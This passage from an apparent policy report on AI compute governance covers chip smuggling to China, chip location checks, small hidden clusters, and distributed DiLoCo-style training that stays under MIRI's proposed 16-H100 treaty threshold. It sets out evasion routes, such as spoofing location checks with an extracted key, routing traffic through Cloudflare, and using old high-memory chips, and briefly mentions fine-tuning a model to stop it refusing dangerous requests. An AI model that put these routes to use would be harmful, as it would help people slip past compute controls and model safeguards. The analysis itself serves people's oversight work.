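The report also estimates how many chips each training run needed, based on the size of the model and the amount of training data. For DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro, the best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips running for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek's earlier V3, which used 2,048. At about 2.9 kW of facility power per chip, the best estimate for V4-Pro comes to 6 or 7 MW. Clymer's satellite program found every site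 above 10 MW, but this cluster would fall below that size. A cluster that could train one of China's leading models may therefore be small enough to escape a search from above, especially if it shares a building with other computers.

#### What never came to light

Public allegations of diversion add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled compute had not appeared in any public case by then.

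The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the public total. Most diverted chips may go through large operations. But investigators are also more likely to notice a company that orders tens of thousands of chips, so the known cases probably underrepresent small deals.

There is direct evidence of a large trade in smaller lots. CNAS found 132 offers of restricted chips in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces, many with photographs of the goods. Among the server listings that gave a figure, the average claimed stock was about 1,200 chips. CNAS considers these numbers unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips that don't exist. The market is visible because sellers have to advertise to find customers, whereas a buyer who already has the chips can stay quiet.

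### Location checks built into chips

The paper trails described so far all depend on somebody else keeping a record. A location check would let the seller or the government find out directly whether a chip is still where its owner claims. In 2025, CNAS proposed such a check, using software that would let the owner of a restricted chip prove that the chip isn't in China.

The usual design relies on the speed of light. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key. A server at a known location sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km and the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server.

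Suppose a company in the Malaysian state of Johor buys 1,000 chips, and the checking server is in nearby Singapore. Replies within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chips aren't in mainland China, whose nearest point is more than 2,000 km away. From Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light, and longer through cables.

A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one might only mean that the network is congested. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, or it might be broken or disconnected. Somebody therefore has to follow up each failed check. The check also depends on the key staying secret, since a smuggler who extracted it could leave a small computer in Johor to answer for a chip in Shanghai.

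Even an imperfect check would give investigators a list of individual chips that had stopped replying, which they rarely have now. Sales records would then show which exporter had sold each chip and to whom. CNAS also suggested requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department whenever restricted chips leave the country or change hands abroad, which would keep those records up to date.

CNAS argued that the Commerce Department could introduce the checks through its existing licensing process, by approving exports on condition that buyers periodically prove where their chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) points out that export controls rely on somebody being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but give the authorities no means of doing either. Nvidia was still developing a tool for tracking its chips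 in October 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

The main advantage of location checks is that they don't become less effective as clusters get smaller. Satellite images and electricity records work only if a site is large enough to look unusual. A location check applies to each chip separately, so eight diverted chips in a back room fail it just as clearly as 10,000 in a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise find no cluster size at which tracking chips from the factory to an approved site stops working, although stealing chips in transit gets easier when a thief needs fewer of them.

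Small clusters could still be hidden among chips that have stopped replying for ordinary reasons. If 20 million chips were subject to checks and 1% were broken, unplugged or behind a faulty connection, 200,000 chips would not reply, as many as in 200 clusters of 1,000. To rule out even one such cluster from the totals alone, the authorities would have to account for more than 99.995% of the chips.

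Checking each owner separately is much more practical. If a company bought 1,200 chips and 1,000 of them have stopped responding, inspectors have good reason to question it. A smuggler could avoid this by buying a few chips from each of several hundred owners, who would then report them broken, but that would be slow and any of the owners could expose the scheme. Inspectors could make this harder by asking owners to return broken chips, or at least show them.

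The checks would also do little about chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to install new software that reveals a chip's location. Most of those chips would remain untracked until they wore out or became obsolete. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an international agreement tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden clusters only among the chips that existed when the agreement began.

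## What a small undetected cluster can do

Inspectors could easily miss a cluster of 100 chips among those already sold. Such a cluster can't contribute much to training a large model, which takes an enormous amount of computation. But even a single server may be enough to run or fine-tune a model that someone else has trained.

### Compute per month

The compute that a cluster delivers is the product of four numbers.

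Compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a job reaches. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory, waiting for each other and recovering from crashes. The table assumes 35% utilization, a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e at 16-bit precision, and a 30-day month. In a month, one server of eight H100s delivers 8 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 2.6 million seconds, or about 7 × 10^21 FLOP.

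| Size (H100e) | Compute in 30 days (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 × 10^21 | 113 years |
| 100 | 9 × 10^22 | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 9 × 10^24 | 33 days |
| 100,000 | 9 × 10^25 | 3 days |

The last column uses the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing them for serious risks. The times are approximate. Training with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as much arithmetic from the same chips, while a badly run cluster may fall well short of 35%.

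### Which models a hidden cluster could train

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) estimates training compute with a standard formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Passing the model's error back through the network takes another 2, and working out how to change each parameter takes 2 more.

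Most large open models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the model on each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. The formula leaves out the extra work of sending tokens to the right part. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* measured that overhead and found that the sparse models needed 1.17 to 1.69 times as many chip-hours as the baseline design.

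DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the active parameters and training tokens of two open-weight models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

A third example is the South Korean model described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which has 33 billion active parameters. Its developers planned it around a budget of roughly 70 days on 512 B200 chips. At 2.5 H100e per chip and 35% utilization, that is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares these models with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020.

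| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100e | Time on 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 1 day |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 12 weeks | 8 days |
| A.X K2 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 13 weeks | 9 days |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 11 months | 32 days |
| A model at ten times the EU line | 10^26 | 9 years | 11 months |

V4-Pro is estimated at 3% below the EU line, but the margin of error is much larger than 3%. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. DeepSeek then trained the model further, which could have taken the total past 10^25. At 2.5 H100e each, 2,250 Blackwell chips would finish pre-training in about 57 days. That is close to the two to three months that Unemployment Labs estimated, but the two figures aren't fully independent because both are calculated from the size of the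 model and the amount of data.

The A.X K2 cluster is the more worrying example for an inspector. Its 512 chips would need about 1.5 MW, roughly as much as a large hospital, and a search from above would be unlikely to find it. V4-Flash took a similar amount of compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Flash performs about as well on reasoning tests as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, leading models of late 2025, if it has more time to think. It does worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, in which the model must take many steps by itself.

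In about three months, an undetected cluster of 1,000 H100e could therefore pre-train a model less than a year behind the leading models of mid-2026. Its owner would also need the training data and the skills. A cluster of 100 H100e would take more than two years, by which time much better models would probably be free to download.

### Running a finished model on one server

A downloaded model needs no pre-training, and running it takes little arithmetic. Generating one token with V4-Pro takes about 2 × 49 billion FLOP, or 10^11. At peak speed, a single H100 could do the arithmetic for 10,000 tokens a second.

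Memory is usually the tighter limit. The chips must hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory, including those inactive for a given token, because the next token may use them.

Memory needed ≈ total parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for each conversation

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its developers store most of them in 4 bits, or half a byte. If they stored all of them this way, the files would take up 800 GB, but some parameters need more bits, so the total is about 960 GB, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The guide also gives settings for a single server with eight H200 chips.

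Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up 1,561 GB, according to Spheron, a cloud company. The table shows which models fit in the memory of one eight-chip server.

| Server | Memory | V4-Flash (146–284 GB) | V4-Pro (960 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H100 | 640 GB | Yes | No | No |
| 8 × H200 | 1,128 GB | Yes | Yes | No |
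| 8 × B200 | 1,536 GB | Yes | Yes | No, by 25 GB |
| 8 × B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The range for V4-Flash covers two versions of the model. Lambda, another cloud company, lists a 146 GB version for B200 chips and a 284 GB version for H100s.

Kimi K3 runs on one B300 server but would need four servers of older H100s. Spheron calculates that a B300 server has 743 GB left over after loading the model, whereas vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says K3 "can barely fit" in one. The leftover memory has to hold the working data for every conversation, so the server can run the model but won't serve many people at once. AMD also got K3 running on eight of its own MI355X chips, so a buyer doesn't need Nvidia hardware.

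Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for commercial use, according to Northflank, which sells cloud software tools. That advice suits a company with thousands of paying customers, but the owner of a diverted server may have only a handful of users and can accept slower answers.

Lambda measured how fast V4-Pro runs on one B200 server. It sent 32 requests at a time, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output. The server produced 912 tokens a second in total, or 28.5 for each request. At about three-quarters of a word per token, each user would get about 21 words a second, five times as fast as most people read. The server would write about 59 million words a day.

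The server processed about 4,600 input and output tokens a second, which used only about 2% of its peak arithmetic speed because the chips spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory. An analyst therefore can't estimate what a small cluster can do from its FLOP/s alone.

Two servers' worth of chips can make a bigger model respond quickly. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, K3 gave a single user 118 tokens a second, according to vLLM's developers. That rose to 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once. Tuning a setup for one user's speed reduces the number of users it can serve.

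K3 is also one of the strongest models available. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that when Moonshot released its parameters in July 2026, it ranked third on the tests of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the largest open model in the world, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). K3.1 Pro may need more than one server.

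Strong models don't have to be that large, however. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single H100 server with about 265 GB to spare. The model ranked first or second among open models on most coding and agent tests. It beat versions of GPT-5.6 on a few agent tests, but lags well behind on expert-level science. That weakness would matter much less to someone who wanted a model to write code around the clock than to someone who wanted help with a difficult chemistry problem.

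### What fine-tuning costs

Someone who fine-tunes a finished model, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests, inherits everything the original developer paid for.

The cheapest common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. A model stores its parameters in large tables, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

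adjusted matrix = W + A × B

If A has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain about 131,000 numbers. The owner trains only those and keeps W fixed, adjusting less than 1% as many numbers as they would by training W.

Most of LoRA's saving is in memory. Training a parameter requires storing not only its value but also its proposed change and some running averages. Spheron's rule of thumb is that LoRA needs about 1.5 times the memory of running the model, and full fine-tuning about 4 times. For V4-Pro, LoRA would need about 1,440 GB, which just fits on a B200 server. Full fine-tuning would need about 3,800 GB, or two B300 servers.

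That second figure is probably too low, because developers usually train a model with more precise numbers than they use to run it. At 16 bits, V4-Pro's parameters alone take up 3,200 GB, and four times that is 12,800 GB. Six B300 servers, only about 110 H100e, would have enough memory.

The arithmetic is a smaller obstacle. Suppose an owner fine-tunes V4-Pro on a billion tokens, about as much text as 7,500 long novels. The formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 1 billion, or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. A B200 server running at 35% of its peak speed would finish in about 12 hours, or in about five days at a tenth of that speed. LoRA would save at most a third of the arithmetic, since the tokens still have to pass through the whole model.

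Pre-training V4-Pro took 33,000 times as much data as this fine-tuning job, and therefore about 33,000 times as much compute. A limit on training compute low enough to catch this job would also cover an enormous number of harmless ones.

### Sixteen chips at Chang Guang

Small clusters can also train useful small models from scratch. Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company, operates the Jilin-1 satellites, whose photographs of the Earth can show objects less than a meter across. In July 2025 its researchers published *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng et al.), which describes a family of models for interpreting these photographs.

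Yi and colleagues used 16 Nvidia A800s for 150 days to train five models, with between 22 million and 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 million images. The A800 is a version of Nvidia's A100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. By Epoch AI's conversion for A100s, the 16 chips amount to about 5 H100e. At 35% utilization, the whole project would have taken about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a four-hundredth of the EU line. One H100 server could do the same work in about three months.

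The researchers then tested the models on tasks such as recognizing objects and spotting changes between two pictures of the same place. For each task they kept the main model frozen and trained only a small addition to it, so an owner could reuse the main model, the part that takes the most compute to train, to recognize a new kind of object. The models beat earlier ones of the same kind on all ten sets of test images.

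The case drew attention because of a war. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had agreed in 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of a Chinese-built satellite. The newspaper linked the satellite to surveillance of American bases. China's foreign ministry denied the report. In May the US State Department imposed sanctions on Chang Guang, accusing it of supplying images that supported Iranian military operations. According to *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026), CNBC reported the connection with Nvidia's chips on December 3.

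It is unclear whether anyone used the models on pictures of the bases, and nobody has established that the chips were diverted. Nvidia says it supplied its Chinese customers legally. The A800 was legal to sell to China until the rules tightened in October 2023, and it is not known when Chang Guang got the chips.

The case does establish that 16 older chips are enough to build models with obvious military uses. The cluster came to light only because its users described it in a paper. The paper listed the chips, memory and network cards in a table, and it was public for 17 months before CNBC's report. A military laboratory with the same equipment would not publish such a paper.

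### Uses that need more chips

Many of the most valuable uses of AI need large clusters, which is why the leading developers keep building larger sites. A critic of strict limits could reasonably argue that an owner with one server has a weak substitute for what those developers have.

One reason is that a large job may need thousands of copies of a model working at once. Lambda's test ran 32 requests in parallel, so one B200 server could support roughly 32 agents at that speed. Working day and night, they would put in as many hours as about 130 full-time employees. Running 10,000 agents would take about 310 servers, which need around 7 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably find sites above 10 MW, so this cluster would be about a third below their threshold. The same servers could support more agents if the agents spent much of their time waiting for other programs to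 respond.

Reinforcement learning uses even more tokens. The model makes many attempts at each task, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A million tasks, with ten attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, would require the model to write 100 billion tokens. At Lambda's measured speed, that would take one B200 server three and a half years, or 50 servers (1,000 H100e) 25 days. Reinforcement learning at this scale is therefore impractical in a back room but quite feasible on a cluster the size of a small data center.

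The final training run also uses only part of the compute needed to develop a new model. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, with reinforcement learning for each, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. Developers also run many smaller experiments to choose a design. An owner can avoid some of these experiments by copying others' work, though copying won't produce a model better than everyone else's. The A.X K2 team, for example, relied partly on published rules of thumb to choose its design.

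Serving the public takes a lot of compute too. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). This hardly matters for diverted compute, because a business with many thousands of customers would be hard to keep secret anyway.

The argument from scale is strongest for training frontier models. It is much weaker for running models, because the developers of open models have already done the training that needs a huge cluster and released the weights. An owner could also easily split agents across servers in several buildings, whereas training one model that way is harder.

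### Which uses escape a search

The table gives a rough minimum cluster size for each use. The last column covers overhead searches and searches of electricity records, when nobody has a tip or a purchase record to follow.

| Use | Cluster | Facility power | Would a search find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a strong open model for a few dozen users or agents | One server | 15–20 kW | Almost certainly not, unless it is in a home |
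| Fine-tune a large open model with LoRA | One or two servers | 20–40 kW | Almost certainly not |
| Train specialized image models in three months | One H100 server | 14 kW | Almost certainly not, unless it is in a home |
| Run about 1,600 agents | 1,000 H100e | 1.3–2 MW | Probably not |
| Pre-train a model like V4-Flash in three months | 1,000 H100e | 1.3–2 MW | Probably not |
| Pre-train a model like V4-Pro in two months | 5,000 H100e | 6–10 MW | Uncertain |
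| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a month | 100,000 H100e | 130–200 MW | Almost certainly |

How alarming these results are depends on the purpose of the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold as the amount above which somebody could violate an agreement, and their analysis doesn't depend on where negotiators set it. If the purpose is to stop anyone from secretly building a model far beyond today's best, the threshold can be fairly high, and existing search methods look adequate against an owner who isn't hiding the signs of the cluster. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would need nine years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

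The broader aims of export controls include keeping AI out of a rival's weapons and intelligence work. One server can be enough for such work, so authorities can't enforce the controls by finding buildings and have to rely on tracking chips and on tips. Lowering the monitoring threshold doesn't fully solve the problem either. The strictest proposal mentioned earlier would start monitoring at 16 H100s, so an owner with eight would be exempt and could still run a model as capable as K2-Horizon.

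## Network traffic and training spread over many small sites

A cluster in an ordinary building with an ordinary electricity bill still needs an internet connection if people elsewhere are to use it. The internet provider can see the volume, timing and addresses of the traffic, but encryption hides the content. A single cluster produces very little traffic that the provider would notice. Splitting a training job among many sites creates more traffic, because the sites must exchange data for months, but it also makes each site smaller.

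### What a single site sends

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put typical link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. This traffic runs over cables inside the building, so an internet provider can't see it.

Running a finished model for remote users sends data out, but text takes up very little space. A cluster generating 10,000 tokens a second would need about 11 B200 servers, or 220 H100e, at the speed Lambda measured for V4-Pro. A token is about four characters, or 4 bytes, so the cluster would send out about 40 kilobytes of text a second.

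10,000 tokens per second × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 320,000 bits per second, or 0.32 Mbit/s

If users' requests are four times as long as the answers, as in Lambda's test, they add another 1.3 Mbit/s. Streaming a high-definition film takes about 5 Mbit/s. Many services send each token in its own small message, and the addressing and formatting could raise outgoing traffic to 10 or 20 Mbit/s, which an office connection can also carry easily.

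Larger transfers are rare. Downloading V4-Pro's 960 GB takes about 21 hours at 100 Mbit/s and looks much like a big backup. The 33 trillion tokens V4-Pro was trained on would take up about 130 TB and need 12 days to download at 1 Gbit/s. They would also fit on half a dozen large hard drives, which the owner could carry in by hand.

### How training can leave the building

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of changes with one number for every parameter in the model. All the groups average their gradients before any of them takes the next step.

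Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take over home connections. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, one data exchange at 60 Mbit/s would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that works in rounds. Several later methods build on it.

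1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends out the difference between the shared copy and its own new version.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared copy.

With M sites, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (shared parameters − the site's parameters after H steps)

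With H = 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss in quality. Later versions also shrink each message. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a site divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. The site stores the changes it left out and adds them to later updates.

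The main drawback is that the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and this gets worse as the number of sites grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single cluster to reach the same quality. Researchers are still reducing this loss of quality. *SPICE* (November 2026) limits it as sites are added by having each site send fewer values to more of the other sites.

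### The largest runs so far

In 2025 Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, over the internet. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24% on a broad knowledge exam with four options per question, no better than guessing. Two runs in 2026 went much better. The table compares them with INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024.

| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) | Pluralis-8B (2026) |
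|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Sites | Up to 14 | Up to 20 at once, 17 on average | 330 over 40 days |
| Hardware at each site | Eight H100s | Eight B200s | Mostly consumer graphics cards |
| Efficiency | Computing 82% of the time | Computing 94.5% of the time | 63% of an H100 cluster's |

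Covenant-72B scored 67% on the same exam, slightly above Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data center on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the largest published run of this kind produced a model about three years behind. The 94.5% figure also reflects only time lost to waiting, not any loss in quality.

Lidin and colleagues report that the sites needed only 70 seconds to communicate after every 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. Those speeds seem too low for a 70-second exchange. With 146-fold compression, one site's update is about 2 GB, and each site downloads updates from up to 19 others, or up to 37 GB per round, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. The reported time fits if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster.

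For someone trying to find these sites by their network traffic, the total volume of data is more useful than the connection speed. Each site would download about 2.5 TB a day and upload about 130 GB, which would be extraordinary for a home but normal for a small hosting company.

Pluralis-8B used slower connections, typically hundreds of megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven consecutive parts, and each machine held only one, so graphics cards with little memory could take part. For every batch, the machines had to send each other intermediate results, which the researchers compressed about 100-fold. Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times without stopping it.

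### How far it could grow

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table keeps up the 20-fold pace.

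Epoch AI estimated how far such networks could grow by looking at earlier projects that pooled many people's computers. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to train a model with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have equipment worth about $30 billion, a sum that would buy enough AI hardware for about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These comparisons suggest that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but that developers using this method are unlikely to gather that much compute this decade.

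This forecast is less reassuring for someone looking for diverted compute, because the main obstacle it describes is recruiting enough participants. A smuggler or government that already has several thousand chips doesn't need volunteers. It can also choose identical hardware and keep all the sites running, which the volunteer projects couldn't do.

### MIRI's line at 16 H100s

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register every "covered chip cluster", meaning one with more than 16 H100e. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers are connected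 at more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they work together on one job over a network.

The treaty's limits on cluster size and training compute reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an owner just below the cluster limit could hardly break the training limit with one site. Combining several such sites used to be impractical because connections outside data centers rarely reach 25 Gbit/s. But methods like DiLoCo can work at 100 Mbit/s, 1/250 of that speed. The treaty would still forbid the combined training run, but an inspector who found one of the sites would see a server room of legal size.

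Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated an owner who exploits this gap, with no more than 16 H100e at each site, connections of 100 Mbit/s and up to about two years for training. The simulator multiplies the compute the chips deliver by an efficiency factor:

efficiency = loss from infrequent exchanges × loss from compression × loss from combining many copies

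Each term is a fraction between 0 and 1. The first two are usually above 0.9, and the third ranges from 0.15 to 0.9. The table shows the cheapest arrangements Rahman found. The GH200 is an Nvidia chip that is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

| Compute after losses (FLOP) | Sites | Chips at each site | Memory at each site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the treaty's limit | 2 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | $1.6 million |
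| 3.3 × 10^24, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | $6.3 million |
| 10^25, the EU line | 34 | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | $3.8 billion |

At the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, training spread over many small sites costs about three times as much as training on a single cluster. The model is also worse than its compute suggests, because each site normally has to hold a whole copy, so the owner trains a model that is too small for that amount of compute. A single cluster could produce an equally good model with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP where the spread-out run uses 10^25, and with about 2 × 10^25 where it uses 10^26.

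The results for larger training runs are much less certain than those for smaller ones. Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with at most 16 sites and models of at most 16 billion parameters, but the simulated networks have up to 250 times as many copies of the model as those experiments. The only larger test, Covenant-72B, did better than the simulator had predicted, but each of its sites would have been a covered cluster, since each site's eight B200s amount to about 20 H100e. Published runs on sites below the covered-cluster threshold have produced models of only about 10 billion parameters.

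#### The memory limit

Older chips are useful to an evader because they have a lot of memory for their speed. An A100 has the same 80 GB as an H100 but about a third of its speed, so 50 A100s stay below the 16 H100e line while holding three times the memory of 16 H100s. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a change that would extend coverage to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

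According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. In the full study, published the next month, Rahman estimates a smaller cost increase of about 50% for a 10^25 FLOP model, though the number of sites needed for equal quality would still rise about fivefold. The largest model that fits at one site falls from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters.

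The new limit would barely affect some of the simulated evaders. The cheapest way to reach 10^24 FLOP uses two sites with 16 H100s each. Each site has exactly 1,280 GB of memory and so remains legal, as do the 4,706 sites that reach 10^26 FLOP. Where the limit does affect evaders, it makes each site smaller. If an owner spends 50% more on hardware and spreads it over five times as many sites, each site has less than a third as much equipment as before and is harder to notice.

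### Would the traffic give it away?

Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as a very weak countermeasure against both private groups and states. The simulated runs can exceed 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic per site, while the average American home connection can download at 310 Mbit/s and upload at 57 Mbit/s.

The traffic would look odder in a house than that comparison suggests. A connection that carries 40 Mbit/s around the clock moves 13 terabytes a month, roughly 20 times what a typical American household uses, and a training site would upload far more than most homes do. But 16 H100s need about 30 kW with cooling, so a house would be a poor choice anyway. In a rented shop or office, the same traffic could come from security cameras or backups.

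The sites also need not send data directly to each other. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare storage and downloaded everyone else's from there. An internet provider watching one site would have seen encrypted transfers to Cloudflare, which millions of businesses use. An owner could also vary the timing of transfers and route them through other countries. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that providers could look for suspicious patterns, but accepts that a competent adversary might evade such checks.

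Slowing everyone's connections would work better. In Rahman's simulation, a cap of 10 Mbit/s raises the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But a government would have to impose the cap on homes and businesses everywhere, because it wouldn't know which connections belonged to the training network.

### Staff, site visits and purchases

MIRI argues that a covert training operation spread over many small sites would almost certainly be discovered. It would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and the owner could never be sure that no technician would report it. Inspecting one site might also expose the rest.

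None of the simulated runs needs that many sites, and the number of staff depends heavily on the number of chips. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, hardware failures and other faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 16 chips would have a fault about every 130 days. A network of 34 sites would have about two faults a week, and one of 170 sites would have about nine. One or two technicians could handle either network if the sites were fairly close together, although equipment in a converted shop would probably fail more often than Meta's. A network of 4,706 sites would have about 36 faults a day and need dozens of technicians.

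Technicians don't have to respond quickly, either. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), researchers at Google describe a version in which a central program combines updates from whichever sites have reported, so one broken site doesn't delay the others. Closing one site wouldn't stop the training for the same reason. In a simulated run on 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, the chips did useful work 86% of the time when divided into 16 independent groups, compared with 40% when they all had to stay in step.

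The number of sites still matters, because the owner has to keep all of them hidden. If each site has the same independent chance p of exposure each year, then

chance that every site stays hidden = (1 − p)^(number of sites × years)

| Sites | Chance that all stay hidden for two years if p = 1% | If p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 50% | 93% |
| 170 | 3% | 71% |
| 4,706 | Almost zero | 0.01% |

Nobody knows the real value of p, and the outcome for the middle row depends on it. A site counts as exposed here only if somebody recognizes it as part of the network. A landlord who finds two server cabinets in a back room probably wouldn't think to report them, since they are legal. The sites' chances of exposure also aren't independent, because a technician who talks could reveal every site he services. In an ordinary DiLoCo run, a seized server would give inspectors the whole model and the address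 it sends updates to, while in a run like Pluralis-8B it would hold only one part of the model.

Chip purchases are harder to disguise than the sites. Reaching 10^25 FLOP under the memory limit would take about 2,700 A100s, with 16 at each of 170 sites. That is nearly seven times as many as Janford Realtor sent to China in the case that led to its prosecution. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China in 2025 is about a hundred times larger, so the black market could probably supply 2,700 today. If governments tracked every new chip, the owner would have to buy old ones, and each seller would be another possible witness.

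#### A private group and a state

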